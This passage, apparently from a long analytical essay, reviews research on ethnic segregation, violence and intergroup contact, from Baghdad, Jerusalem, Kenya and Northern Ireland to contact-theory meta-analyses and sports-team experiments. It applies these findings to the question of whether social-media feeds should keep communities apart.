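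Kaufmann proposes separating groups permanently. A more modest version separates them only during a crisis, with a curfew, a line of soldiers or a barrier, until the danger passes or the police regain control. Permanent separation is justified only if fear will last as long as the groups stay mixed, while a curfew requires only that the coming days be unusually dangerous. Similarly, a platform could hold back inflammatory posts for a week after a killing or keep two communities' feeds apart indefinitely. A curation system scored on hostile replies would tend to make temporary separation permanent, because those replies would probably increase whenever it let the communities see each other's posts again.

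### Forbes and the two correlations

In *Ethnic Conflict* (1997), H. D. Forbes argues against relying on contact, and the argument doesn't depend on war. Forbes accepts that individuals who get to know each other generally like each other better, but argues that more contact between culturally distinct groups sometimes leads to more intense conflict. Both can be true because the first claim is about individuals and the second is about whole groups.

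In an invented example, 10% of residents in one town have a friend from the other group. They rate that group at 60 degrees on a feeling thermometer, and everyone else rates it at 40. In a second town, the groups mix much more, and 40% of residents have such a friend. But the groups there also compete for housing and argue over which language the schools should use. Residents with a friend in the other group rate it at 50 degrees, and the rest rate it at 20.

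first town: 0.10 × 60 + 0.90 × 40 = 42

second town: 0.40 × 50 + 0.60 × 20 = 32

In both towns, people with a friend in the other group feel warmer toward that group than people without one. Yet the town with more of these friendships is colder overall. A researcher would therefore conclude that contact goes with more goodwill when surveying individuals in either town, but with less when comparing the two towns.

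Forbes returned to these two correlations in *Ethnic Conflict and the Contact Hypothesis* and argued that the usual theory of contact obscures the puzzle more than it explains it. But neither correlation establishes a cause. Friendly people may make more friends, and a town with plenty of jobs may attract both mixing and competition. Forbes's distinction still matters for interpreting feed experiments. A trial that shows a few thousand users more posts from the other side measures the effect on individuals while the society around them stays the same. If a platform did this to everybody, politicians and community leaders might also respond, in ways the trial couldn't detect.

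### Violence at intermediate levels of mixing

Yaneer Bar-Yam's group at the New England Complex Systems Institute studied how the geographic distribution of groups relates to violence. Bar-Yam (2016), in *How can we stop ethnic violence?*, assumes that many people prefer neighbours like themselves. In a simulation, this preference turns a random mixture into patches of one group or the other, and the patches grow over time. The researchers then examined real maps for patches of one group surrounded by others. They reported violence where patches were roughly 20 to 60 kilometres across, and none where they were smaller or larger.

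Bar-Yam's explanation rests on who sets the rules in public places. In a well-mixed area, no group expects its own customs to prevail in the street. Where patches are very large, each group's customs prevail in its own region and most people seldom meet outsiders. In patches of intermediate size, a community is big enough to expect control of its public spaces, but outsiders regularly pass through them. Bar-Yam takes twenty kilometres, about as far as a person can walk in a day, as a natural size for a community.

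Using the 1991 census of the former Yugoslavia, the group reported a 90% geographical correlation between the areas it marked as vulnerable and actual violence. Switzerland has several languages and religions but little violence. Bar-Yam attributes this to mountains, lakes and the borders of its self-governing cantons. The exception was an area where French and German speakers lived on either side of an easily crossed mountain range, and the conflict there led to a new canton in 1979.

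This finding gives only partial support to separation. Where groups have already clustered, Bar-Yam recommends local self-government within a shared country, and a summary by the institute, NECSI, adds that fully integrated societies also live in peace. Violence is highest in the middle of the range and falls as groups become either more mixed or more separated. This curve resembles the hump in the two-group opinion model, and it might likewise be quicker for an automatic system to finish separating two half-separated communities than to mix them.

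The political scientist Nils Weidmann and a co-author re-examined the original 2007 analysis and concluded that it added little to earlier research. They objected to its selection of groups and regions, its unit of analysis and its null hypothesis, which is the baseline prediction a model is tested against. The null hypothesis matters because if a map marks two thirds of a country as dangerous, about two thirds of randomly located violence would fall inside the marked area, so a high match alone proves little. They also found that the model did not generalize from one case to another, which makes the 20 and 60 kilometre limits a poor basis for policy somewhere new.

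### Baghdad: attacks, flight and then calm

Sunni and Shia Muslims had long lived side by side in Baghdad until a wave of sectarian killing in 2006 and 2007 drove them into separate districts. Violence then fell sharply. In *Violence and Ethnic Segregation*, Weidmann and Salehyan (2013) used an agent-based model, which simulates many individuals following simple rules, to test whether the separation could explain the fall.

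The simulation began with maps of where each group lived and where attacks had taken place. A minority of the simulated residents were insurgents, and only they attacked people. In one version an insurgent's chance of attacking was constant, and in another it depended on the local ethnic mix. Residents moved away after attacks, so districts became more ethnically uniform. In a further version, police removed some of the insurgents.

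A hypothetical example shows why violence falls after most members of one group flee. Suppose 20 insurgents in a district each meet one random resident a day, and attack in 10% of cases if that person belongs to the other group. When the other group makes up half of the district, there is an average of 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 attack a day. Once most of its members have fled and its share has dropped to 10%, the average falls to 0.2 attacks a day, because the insurgents meet fewer potential targets, even though they are as hostile as before.

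With the same numbers, police who arrest half the insurgents at the start prevent half an attack a day, along with some of the flight that would have followed. If they wait until the district has nearly emptied, they prevent only a tenth of an attack a day. This explains why Weidmann and Salehyan found that even a little policing greatly reduced later violence when it came early, but that its effect faded quickly with delay. Their finding supports fast action in a crisis, but the action is arresting attackers, which doesn't require residents to move.

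Weidmann and Salehyan reported that the patterns of violence and segregation in Baghdad were consistent with attacks followed by migration. They said they couldn't fully settle what caused the decline in violence, because the United States had sent about 30,000 extra soldiers to Iraq at the same time, in the surge.

Civilian deaths in Iraq fell from more than 1,700 in May 2007 to around 500 in December, and averaged around 200 a month from mid-2008 to mid-2011. One journalist's explanation was that "there was no one left to kill". In *Testing the Surge*, Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro compared explanations for the drop using military records of 193,264 violent incidents and other "significant activities", and interviews with 70 officers. They rejected the journalist's explanation because the locations of the killings gave little reason to think the killing was ending on its own by mid-2007.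 They argued that the surge and an uprising of Sunni tribes against al-Qaida in Iraq together reduced the violence, and that neither would have been enough alone.

The Baghdad model describes a process that could produce calm, but the closer study of events suggests that something else was needed to stop the war. Even if separation did contribute, militias brought it about through murder, kidnapping and threats. An evaluation that began after people had fled would miss most of the harm involved in separating them.

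### Jerusalem: when does an encounter turn violent?

The Baghdad model barely covered how relations between groups vary. *Group Segregation and Urban Violence* (Bhavnani, Donnay and colleagues, 2013) made those relations central to a model of Jerusalem. Its residents were Palestinians, ultra-Orthodox Jews, and secular or moderately Orthodox Jews, placed in the city's 77 neighbourhoods according to population data. Israeli security forces were a fourth party.

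At each turn, a resident meets a random person from the immediate surroundings. Whether the resident attacks depends on the social distance between their groups and on the resident's own threshold for violence. Social distance here is a number from 0 to 1 for the tension between two groups, which Bhavnani and colleagues estimated by fitting the model and did not take from a survey. In slightly simplified notation, the chance of violence is

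$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\tau - \theta)/0.05}} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \theta = \frac{(1 - v) + (1 - d) + s}{3}$$

where $\tau$ is social distance and $\theta$ is the threshold. The threshold falls with the memory of recent violence nearby, $v$, and with the discrimination that the resident's group perceives, $d$. It rises with the level of policing, $s$. All three run from 0 to 1. When social distance equals the threshold, the chance is 50%, and small differences either way change it a lot.

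In an example with invented inputs, a resident has a social distance of 0.5, no memory of violence, perceived discrimination of 0.2 and no police nearby. The threshold is (1 + 0.8 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.6, which gives a 12% chance of violence. An attack in the street raises the memory term to 0.6, which lowers the threshold to 0.4 and raises the chance of violence to 88%. If police then arrive in full strength, the threshold rises to 0.73 and the chance falls below 1%.

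Memories and police presence both fade if nothing further happens. Residents in this model may meet security forces as well as each other, and meetings with security forces can also turn violent. After each encounter, a resident may move to a calmer neighbourhood where their own group is well represented.

Bhavnani and colleagues tried many combinations of social distance and discrimination and kept those that best matched recorded violence. The simulation correctly classified 59 of the 77 neighbourhoods as violent or not for 2001 to 2004, the period of the second Palestinian uprising, and 64 for 2005 to 2009. The first result is only slightly better than guessing that every neighbourhood was violent, which would have been right for 53. In the second period, the best blanket guess, that no neighbourhood was violent, would have been right for only 40. The correlation between simulated and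 actual numbers of incidents was also higher in the second period, at 0.65 against 0.33. The model only covers encounters near home, but during the uprising many people attacked far from home or at symbolic sites.

Bhavnani and colleagues then ran the fitted model on four possible futures for the city. These are average changes over 100 runs each, compared with the model's version of 2005 to 2009:

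| Future | Main changes | Violent events | Neighbourhoods with violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Israel keeps the whole city; more Jewish settlement in the east | +6% | +3% |
| Clinton parameters | Palestinians govern most Palestinian areas; less movement between the two sides | −33% | −10% |
| Palestinian proposal | A stricter east–west division; some Jewish neighbourhoods dismantled | −42% | −19% |
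| Return to 1967 | A full division along the old border; residents relocate | −52% | −32% |

The more a plan separates the groups, the more violence falls. The remaining violence is concentrated near the new dividing lines. President Clinton's 2000 plan, known as the Clinton parameters, would therefore make the city calmer on average, but not for people living along the boundary.

The table overstates the case for separating residents. The three plans that reduce violence also transfer much of East Jerusalem to Palestinian control, so Palestinians encounter Israeli forces less often, and part of the reduction in violence comes from that change in policing. In the simulations, about 1 in 1,000 encounters overall turned violent, but the rate reached 1 in 10 for encounters between Palestinians and security forces.

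These runs also hold social distance constant, which is the assumption that matters most for feeds. The earlier example of the invented resident shows what can happen when social distance changes.

At a social distance of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6, about 119 of every 1,000 encounters turn violent. Halving the encounters to 500 cuts the violent ones to about 60. But if separation also raises social distance to 0.6, half of those 500 encounters, or 250, turn violent.

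Bhavnani and colleagues found that small shifts in relations between the groups changed the results profoundly. When relations worsened, the benefit of the Clinton parameters disappeared. When relations improved, business as usual, which adds no new separation, reduced violence about as much as a return to the 1967 border. They conclude that reducing contact can dampen violence while social distance is high, and that integration is promising where social distance is low. They take no position on whether dividing a city is desirable.

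### Ahmedabad, the Rift Valley and Northern Ireland

Hindu–Muslim violence in Ahmedabad, India, in 2002 fits the argument for separation. A 2008 study by Field and colleagues, cited by Bhavnani and colleagues, found significantly more violence in mixed neighbourhoods than in segregated ones. Mumbai's riots a decade earlier followed a similar pattern. Attackers killed Muslims in mostly Hindu localities, while several mostly Muslim neighbourhoods stayed free of violence. An enclave can evidently protect people from mobs during a riot.

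In *Does Local Ethnic Segregation Lead to Violence?*, however, Kasara (2017) studied about 700 small localities in Kenya's Rift Valley and found that segregation increased the violence that followed the 2007 election. Segregated places had fewer violent disputes between individuals because people from different groups met less often. But people there also had fewer chances for good experiences with each other, and trust was lower. Kasara argues that low trust makes it easier for political leaders and extremists to win support for communal attacks.

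This resembles the worry about feeds, because the segregated localities would have looked more peaceful by a count of everyday disputes, right up to the election. The simulated town of Abdurahman and colleagues partly matched this pattern, since segregation there reduced hostile acts without improving attitudes.

People may also have segregated because they feared violence, which would produce the same correlation. To address this, Kasara used the history of land settlement as an instrument, a factor that affects where groups live but has no other connection to the violence under study. If older settlement decisions made some places more segregated, and those places later had more violence, fear of that violence can't have caused the difference in segregation. The method fails if land settlement left grievances that people fought over in 2007, which is a reasonable concern in a region of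 farmers.

In Northern Ireland, high barriers known as peace walls separate some Catholic and Protestant districts. In *Does Segregation Work to Prevent Ethnic Violence?*, Balcells, Daniels and Escriba-Folch analysed police records of sectarian incidents from 2005 to 2012 in each ward, a small administrative area. The incidents ranged from verbal abuse and property damage to riots and physical attacks. Some wards had as many as 78 incidents in a year, and 7% of wards had none in the whole period.

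Violence was most intense where the two communities were of similar size and in contact. These places included mixed wards and overwhelmingly Catholic wards next to overwhelmingly Protestant ones, even with a peace wall between them. Balcells and colleagues suggest that both communities treat these border areas as disputed territory, and that separation worsens the dispute by reducing trust and making each side seem more threatening.

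Their conclusion that the walls look quite futile goes further than the evidence. Authorities build walls where they expect trouble, so a high count beside a wall may still be lower than it would have been without one. The data do show that a barrier several metres high doesn't end hostility between the people on either side. They also show that mixing alone didn't protect a ward, since evenly mixed wards were among the violent places.

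### Partition between countries

Partition, which divides a state so that groups govern separate territories, is another test of separation, at the scale of whole countries. Critics have complained that its supporters relied on a few hand-picked cases. In response, *Partitioning to Peace* compares outcomes systematically and accounts for where each group ended up living. Johnson (2010), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic Civil War*, examined ethnic civil wars that ended between 1945 and 2004 and found that partition improved the odds of lasting peace only when it separated the groups completely.

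This is the best statistical support for Kaufmann, but it requires complete separation, which is hard to achieve. A new border usually leaves some people on the wrong side, and completing the separation means moving them or letting militias force them out. Bar-Yam cites Kashmir as an area that the division of India and Pakistan left mixed, and where violence continued. Complete separations may also differ from partial ones in other ways. For instance, one side may have already won, and that victory may explain some of the peace.

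Studies of countries that have not split tend to count against keeping groups apart. *Segregation and the onset of civil war* reports that segregation predicts the start of civil wars, and that measures of ethnic diversity no longer do so in its main datasets after accounting for segregation. *Segregation and social conflict* also links segregation to more conflict. To test whether the link is causal, it uses an instrument that predicts a country's segregation from whether the same ethnic groups live in neighbouring countries. But ethnic kin across a border can supply money, weapons and refuge, which would affect conflict directly and weaken the test.

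Weidmann (2009), in *Critical Configurations*, asked why geographically concentrated groups fight more often. They might care more about their territory, or they might organize more easily because their members interact so much. Weidmann's analysis supported the second explanation. Kasara found it unlikely that segregation in the Rift Valley led to violence by helping groups organize, and attributed the effect to lost trust. They may both be right, because Weidmann studied groups' involvement in civil wars, which take far more organization than the attacks between local communities that Kasara studied.

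### Why the findings conflict

Researchers disagree partly because they compare areas of different sizes. For example, a city might have four wards in a row, two Catholic and then two Protestant, with all the violence along the border between the two groups. A researcher comparing wards would find the violence in uniform wards and blame segregation. Another researcher who merged the middle two wards into one district would find all the violence in an evenly mixed district and blame mixing, even though nobody had moved.

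Deadly violence during the Troubles, the conflict in Northern Ireland from 1968 to 1998, occurred inside single-community enclaves as well as where the communities met. *Diversity and violence during conflict migration* describes the enclaves as both refuges and bases for planning attacks. Across 582 wards, a ward's casualties had no visible link to how evenly it was divided between the communities. Rohner, Mueller and Schönholzer (2022), in *Ethnic violence across space*, therefore used data from 24 ethnic conflicts to estimate how far violence reaches when armed groups choose where to recruit fighters. In their model, a ward's danger depends on who lives within reach of it as well as who lives in it.

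A single measure of mixing omits the balance of power between groups, which may also affect violence. *Shared Space* (Cunningham and Weidmann, 2010) found that conflict with the state was most likely in regions that contained several groups, one of them dominant. *Modeling civil violence in Afghanistan* (Bhavnani and Choi, 2012) found more simulated attacks on civilians in mixed areas, especially where one armed group had strong but incomplete control.

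Violence also changes where people live, so segregation and violence affect each other. Weidmann compared Bosnia's settlement before and after its war and found that populations had shifted in ways that reduced rival claims to the same territory. *Violence and the Changing Ethnic Map* argues that armies fight to control contested places, and that the fighting changes who lives there. Violence can change attitudes too. In *How indiscriminate violence fuels conflicts between groups*, Schutte, Ruhe and Linke (2021) used repeated surveys in Nairobi and Mombasa to examine whether indiscriminate attacks create fear that leads to prejudice and calls for segregation.

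This can bias a study in either direction. If people flee the most violent districts, those districts will become segregated. Segregation will then look harmful if the study counts the violence that preceded the flight, and protective if it counts only what came after, when the districts are quiet.

Evidence from Belfast supports both sides of the argument over segregation. According to research that Bhavnani and colleagues review, segregation reduced hate crimes there in the 1970s by limiting opportunities for contact. Other research in the same review found that the segregation, which earlier violence had caused, helped to politicize Catholic and Protestant identities and contributed to renewed violence in later decades. The length of follow-up therefore matters, because a study that ended after five years could have recorded the drop in hate crimes but missed the later harm.

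Social distance probably explains much of what is left. Keeping people apart prevents more attacks when a larger share of encounters would turn violent. As in the opinion models with repulsion, the right policy depends on how socially distant people already are. Ahmedabad during a riot and a Kenyan district in an ordinary year differ greatly in this respect, even if their settlement patterns look alike.

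### From streets to feeds

Online, too, fewer encounters mean fewer chances for conflict, and Kasara's explanation for the Rift Valley could also apply. If feeds that keep communities apart prevent small quarrels but also remove chances to build trust, residents may be more willing to believe a leader who calls the other side dangerous. That depends on whether seeing the other side's posts builds any trust, and a later section reviews the evidence.

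If a platform gave two communities separate feeds, their members would still meet in the comments under the local newspaper's posts or on the football club's page. Hostility might concentrate there, as it did along the peace walls in Northern Ireland. If the platform's operators noticed, they might be tempted to separate the comments too.

Kaufmann's argument depends on physical protection, which does not carry over to content curation. Moving a family behind a defensible line puts distance between it and a militia, but hiding posts leaves hostile neighbors on the same street with the same rifles. It could also make the security dilemma worse, because each side would keep reading alarming claims about the other from its own members while seeing fewer posts that might correct them. Removing posts that carry threats or organize attacks may protect people, but that doesn't require hiding everything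 else the community writes.

Distances on a map have no obvious online equivalent either. Bar-Yam's limits refer to how far people walk and who uses the town square, while an online argument can involve someone a thousand kilometres away. The Jerusalem model did worst in the years when attackers travelled across the city, and almost all online interaction also takes place across distance.

Separating feeds is much less disruptive than separating people. Nobody loses a home, and engineers can undo the change in an afternoon, so temporary separation is more practical online than it has ever been on the ground. On the night of a killing, a platform could slow the spread of strangers' posts about it between the two communities for 72 hours and announce when the restriction would end. The evidence from riots makes this measure reasonable to try, though none of these studies tested it. Permanent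 separation has much weaker support. Kaufmann reserves it for places on the edge of mass killing, a far more serious situation than a rise in rude replies.

Separating people through their feeds costs little, but they may not know it has happened, because each person sees only an ordinary feed. By contrast, residents of Belfast can see a peace wall, argue about it and campaign to have it taken down.

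## The case for contact, and what experiments find

In the 1940s the US Merchant Marine began to put Black and white seamen on the same ships. The more voyages white seamen made with Black colleagues, the better their racial attitudes became. A few years later, researchers interviewed white women in four public housing projects. Two in Newark kept Black and white families in separate buildings, while two in New York assigned homes without regard to race. The women in New York thought more highly of their Black neighbours. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) cites both studies as early support for the view that contact reduces prejudice.

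If that view is right, separate feeds could be a mistake even if they ended every online quarrel in a city, because residents would miss experiences that might have made them less hostile.

### Allport's conditions and Pettigrew's channels

The psychologist Gordon Allport gave the theory its best-known form in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). Allport didn't think that just any contact would help. A family that meets members of another group only as its servants may become surer than ever that they belong beneath it. Contact should reduce prejudice when it meets four conditions:

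- The groups have equal status in the situation, whatever their standing outside it.
- They share a common goal.
- They cooperate to reach it.
- Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

Suppose the river in the imaginary city is about to flood, and residents of both communities spend the night filling sandbags. They work as equals, they all want to keep the water out, neither community has enough people to do it alone, and the mayor and the clergy of both sides have asked people to help. An argument in the comments under a news post usually meets none of these conditions.

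Without these conditions, Allport warned, "the more contact the more trouble". *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) quotes this line and mentions an experiment that fits it. Researchers sent Spanish speakers to wait at commuter train stations in the United States, and non-Hispanic passengers who saw them but didn't talk to them became more prejudiced. A feed full of strangers' posts may be more like that platform than the sandbag example, as a later section discusses.

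Thomas Pettigrew, a student of Allport's, later described four ways contact could work. A resident who expected the others to shirk sees them working at four in the morning and corrects a false belief. Someone who has cooperated with people all night may find it awkward to keep despising them, and so changes the attitude to fit the behaviour. Some volunteers become friends. And some go home less certain that their own community's customs are the only sensible ones, which Pettigrew described as reassessing the norms of one's own group.

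In *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, Pettigrew and Tropp (2008) tested whether contact reduces prejudice by increasing knowledge of the other group, reducing anxiety about meeting its members, or increasing empathy. A feed could plausibly supply the knowledge, but it is harder to see how reading alone would make anyone less nervous about a conversation.

### Varshney on riots and rumours

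The political scientist Ashutosh Varshney makes a case for contact that doesn't depend on reducing prejudice. In *Ethnic Conflict and Civic Life*, he compared three pairs of Indian cities. The cities in each pair had similar proportions of Hindus and Muslims, but one had repeated riots and the other was mostly peaceful. In the peaceful cities, Hindus and Muslims more often belonged to the same business associations, trade unions, professional bodies and political parties. Everyday ties, such as visiting each other's homes, also helped, but Varshney thought that organizations held up better in large cities when politicians tried to divide people.

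Riots often begin with a rumour, for instance that a mob has attacked a temple. In a city with a mixed traders' association, a Hindu shopkeeper can ring a Muslim colleague who works near the temple and learn within minutes that nothing has happened. Members could also lose their shops in a riot, so they have reason to pass the news on and press the police to act. Without such ties, the rumour spreads through one community, and nobody its members trust can contradict it.

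A system that cut exposure between communities would probably weaken these ties as well. It would rank all posts from the other community lower, including the association's notices and the colleague's post saying that the temple is fine.

Varshney's comparison can't establish whether mixed organizations prevent riots, because riots drive people out of these organizations and the causation may run as strongly in that direction. Steven Wilkinson, another political scientist, emphasized state governments more, which tend to order the police to stop riots when they need minority votes. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a mixed business lobby is one of the groups that can demand such an order.

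### The shrinking estimate

Contact theory has attracted hundreds of studies, and researchers have combined them in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. Pettigrew and Tropp's 2006 review covered 515 studies with about 250,000 people in 38 countries. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was about −0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 means that prejudice falls in perfect step with contact. A standard formula converts the size of a correlation $r$ into standard deviations:

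$$\frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}} = \frac{2 \times 0.21}{\sqrt{1 - 0.21^2}} \approx 0.43\sigma$$

In 94% of the samples, people with more contact were less prejudiced. But only 5% of the studies were true experiments. Most were surveys that asked people about their contacts and their attitudes, and tolerant people may seek more contact. Pettigrew and Tropp answered that the correlation was stronger in samples where people had no choice about the contact (−0.28) than where they had some choice (−0.19) or a free choice (−0.22). The experiments, which are more rigorous than surveys, found a stronger correlation still (−0.34).

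Paluck and colleagues were stricter, including only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day after it began. They found 27. The average effect was almost the same, at 0.39σ, and 24 of the 27 results were positive. However, the three experiments with a pre-analysis plan, in which researchers set out beforehand how they will analyse their data, averaged 0.016σ, against 0.451σ for the rest. None of the experiments on racial or ethnic prejudice included anyone over 25.

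Later reviews lowered the average further.

| Review | Evidence | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006 | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43σ |
| Paluck and colleagues, 2019 | 27 experiments | 0.39σ |
| Gwen-Jirō Clochard, 2024 version | 44 papers reporting experiments | 0.22σ |
| Matt Lowe, 2025 | 25 preregistered experiments that isolate contact | 0.08σ |

In the imaginary city, ratings of the other community on a feeling thermometer have a standard deviation of 20 degrees. The top estimate in the table therefore corresponds to 8.6 degrees and the bottom one (0.08σ) to 1.6 degrees. On a yes-or-no question, an effect of 0.08σ would raise the share of favourable answers from 50% to 54%.

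### Publication bias, and what preregistration changes

Publication bias arises because studies with statistically significant results are more likely to be published. Suppose that contact improves attitudes by 0.1σ, and that many research teams test it, each with 50 people in a contact group and 50 in a control group. Chance alone typically shifts a team's estimate by about 0.2σ, so by the usual standard an estimate must reach about 0.39σ to be significant. About 7 in 100 teams will reach that threshold, largely by luck, and their average estimate will be nearly 0.5σ. If journals publish only those results, a reviewer who averages them will overstate the effect almost fivefold. Publishing only significant results distorts large studies much less, because a team with 1,000 people in each group needs only 0.09σ for significance.

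Reviewers worry when small studies report bigger effects than large ones. Paluck and colleagues found this pattern, and when they projected it to a study of unlimited size, the expected effect was about zero, although the margin of error was very wide.

Choices within a study can have a similar effect, usually without any intent to mislead. If contact did nothing and a team measured ten unrelated attitudes, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one showed a significant difference. The team might then sincerely decide that this attitude was the one that mattered.

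Preregistration makes both problems visible. Before the experiment, researchers post a public plan that names their main outcomes, so anyone can later check which studies never appeared and which planned outcomes went unreported. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, searched 2,483 entries in three registries and found 53 suitable contact experiments. Results were available for 41 of them, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. Lowe counted only the outcomes that researchers had named in advance as primary, and the papers reported 92% of these on average. The warning signs disappeared in these results. Small studies no longer reported larger effects, and results no longer piled up just past the threshold for significance.

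The 0.08σ figure comes from the 25 experiments that isolate contact, for example by comparing players on mixed teams with players on single-group teams. The average was 0.13σ in comparisons between a whole programme, such as job training with members of another group, and no programme.

This casts doubt on Pettigrew and Tropp's finding that experiments produce the largest effects. Their 36 experimental samples contained 2,947 people, or about 82 each, and studies that small are vulnerable to publication bias. Most of their checks found little bias, but one suggested that many small studies with weak results were missing. After correction for those, the overall relation between contact and prejudice was no longer significant, though it remained significant in the studies with the best controls.

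Bias explains only part of the decline, because the reviews also cover different prejudices. Contact worked especially well against prejudice towards disabled people, and leaving out those studies cuts Paluck and colleagues' average effect from 0.39σ to 0.20σ. Only 2% of Lowe's experiments concern disability. The choice of outcomes also affects the average. For 13 experiments in both Lowe's review and Clochard's 2024 version, Lowe's method gives an average of 0.04σ and Clochard's gives 0.12σ.

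Lowe estimates that the true effect of a new programme would fall between about −0.2σ and 0.35σ in 95% of cases, and between 0 and 0.15σ in the middle half. About a quarter of programmes would make relations worse. Most of those would do so only slightly, since just one programme in 40 would fall below −0.2σ, which is equivalent to a drop of 4 degrees on the imaginary city's thermometer.

### Football, cricket and a food factory

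Averages like these combine very different kinds of contact. Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, tested contact after a war. In 2014 the Islamic State (ISIS) drove about 100,000 Christians from their homes, and many believed that Muslim neighbours had helped. Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian football teams in two northern cities and gave each team three extra players for a two-month league. A random draw decided whether the newcomers were Muslims or Christians. The Muslim players had also fled ISIS. The league came close to meeting Allport's conditions, since teammates wanted to win, had to cooperate and played as equals, and local Christian leaders had endorsed it.

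Christians with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely than other players to be willing to join a mixed team the next season. They were 26 points more likely to vote to give a sportsmanship prize to a Muslim from another team. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims at least once a week. Old teams staying together doesn't fully explain this, because 15% of the mixed teams had recruited more Muslim players from other teams or the neighbourhood.

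Mousa detected no change in players' behaviour off the pitch. Every player received an $8 voucher for a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, 40 minutes away by car, and an invitation to a dinner with players of both religions and their families. Players could also give their $1 survey fee to a church group or to a charity that served everyone. Having had Muslim teammates made no clear difference to any of these choices, or to how comfortable players felt about having Muslim neighbours. It did make them more likely to call Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions arbitrary. The results on and off the pitch aren't perfectly comparable, because driving to Mosul takes more time, fuel and courage than voting for a good sport.

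Lowe used cricket leagues in India to study contact between teammates separately from contact between opponents. Some men played with teammates of their own caste and others with men from other castes, and a separate random draw decided which teams they faced. Players whose teammates all came from other castes later picked about 50% more men from other castes for a future team. VoxDev's research summary *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?* reports that contact between teammates increased friendships and made trade across castes more efficient, while contact between opponents reduced both. Lowe describes the estimates for opponents as negative but imprecise.

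Lowe also paid some teams for their joint performance and others for individual performance. The benefits of contact were similar in both cases, so some rivalry within a team didn't reduce them once the players had a common goal.

The 0.08σ average excludes the opponents' results because Lowe had not specified them in advance. It therefore mostly describes contact that researchers arranged in the hope of improving relations. People meet in comment threads without anyone arranging it, and many of these encounters are more like a match between rival teams.

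In *Religious Divisions and Production Technology*, Ghosh (2025) randomly assigned workers at a food-processing plant in West Bengal to mixed Hindu–Muslim teams or Hindu-only teams. About 600 workers took part, according to Ghosh's account on a World Bank blog. On production lines where each worker depended constantly on the others, mixed teams produced less at first, but the difference disappeared within four months. In jobs that needed little coordination, mixing didn't affect output. Hindus' attitudes towards Muslims improved mainly in the jobs that needed close coordination, where mixing had initially lowered output.

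A manager who judged the teams on their first month would have had good reason to separate the workers, but would have split up the teams with the most to gain. A platform operator who reduces contact between groups because of hostile replies could make the same mistake.

### When well-designed contact fails or backfires

Norway's army has tested contact under conditions that few programmes could match. Recruits of equal rank shared rooms for eight weeks, trained for the same tasks and answered to the same officers. In one of the experiments that Lowe reviews, contact with ethnic-minority soldiers improved recruits' views of immigrants' work ethic but not their views on whether immigrants made Norway a better place to live. In Hungary, researchers randomized the seating plans of school classes, so pupils spent several hundred hours beside a deskmate they hadn't chosen. Among more than 2,000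 pupils, the researchers found that sitting next to someone from another ethnic group had no detectable effect on discrimination or friendships.

Among the preregistered experiments, in-person contact that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better than the rest, and neither did longer contact. The small average effect is therefore hard to attribute to short experiments, even though the median one involves only about an hour of contact.

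Contact has occasionally made relations worse on some measures. In Lebanon, researchers placed Lebanese and Syrian teenagers in mixed or separate classes for a 12-week programme of psychological and social support. Two weeks after it ended, those from mixed classes expressed less prejudice, but they were 5 percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The Lebanese teenagers accounted for the drop, and the researchers suggest they may have felt they had already had plenty of contact.

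A two-week camp for teenage boys in West Bengal had a similar result. Some teams had five Hindus and five Muslims, and others had eight Hindus and two Muslims. Boys with more teammates from the other religion were 0.22σ less willing to play with a stranger from that religion, and this time the effect came from the Hindus. But the camp as a whole raised an overall index of relations between the groups, by 0.15σ for Hindu campers and 0.1σ for Muslims, compared with boys who hadn't attended. The friendships campers made across religious lines lasted at least a year.

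Equal group sizes may be part of the problem, because each side is then large enough to keep to itself or to feel threatened. When Indonesia resettled people from different regions together, communities with many small ethnic groups integrated better than those with a few large ones. Northern Ireland's evenly divided wards were also among its more violent ones. A platform that tried to correct separate feeds by filling half of everyone's feed with posts from the other community might be choosing an unusually bad proportion.

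The effect of contact also depends on what people would do without it. In Nigeria, Christian and Muslim men took a 16-week computer course in mixed or single-religion classes, while others took no course. The mixed classes didn't reduce prejudice. But in a game with real money, men from the single-religion classes favoured their own religion more than men who had taken no course did. They were more generous to both groups, but much more so to their own.

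That result is worrying for separate feeds, where people spend time with their own group that they might have spent with the other, but it looks like an exception. Five of Lowe's experiments compared spending time with one's own group to having no programme, and the average effect on relations with the other group was 0.03σ, with a margin of error from −0.08σ to 0.13σ.

### The generalization problem

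Nobody can meet every member of a group, so contact theory relies on generalization, which means that people who think better of the members they meet also think better of the whole group. Pettigrew and Tropp found that this generalization was nearly complete. Contact correlated at −0.23 with prejudice towards the people involved and at −0.21 with prejudice towards their group.

The preregistered experiments show much less carry-over to the whole group. Lowe compared outcomes within the same experiment and found that effects on attitudes and behaviour towards the whole group were 0.14σ to 0.2σ smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people met. The size of this gap is uncertain because only about a dozen comparisons allow the test, but the football and cricket players showed the same pattern. Some generalization still seems to occur, since 85% of the results behind the 0.08σ average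 concern the whole group.

Some of the loss may be reasonable. Suppose a resident has dealt with 20 members of the other community and found 2 of them friendly, so they expect 10% of the community to be friendly. One more friendly person raises the estimate to 3 out of 21, or 14%. Ten more friendly people raise it to 12 out of 30, or 40%. But ten pleasant evenings with the same person are still evidence about one person. The resident may also decide that this friend is "not like the rest of them", which psychologists call subtyping, and then the estimate doesn't change.

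In a field experiment in India, Hindus worked for six days either with the same Muslim or with a different Muslim each day. Working with the same person did more to build social and economic ties, but beliefs about Muslims in general changed only among those who worked with several. According to VoxDev, neither kind of contact generalized fully, and Lowe reports that neither changed how participants behaved towards Muslims they hadn't met.

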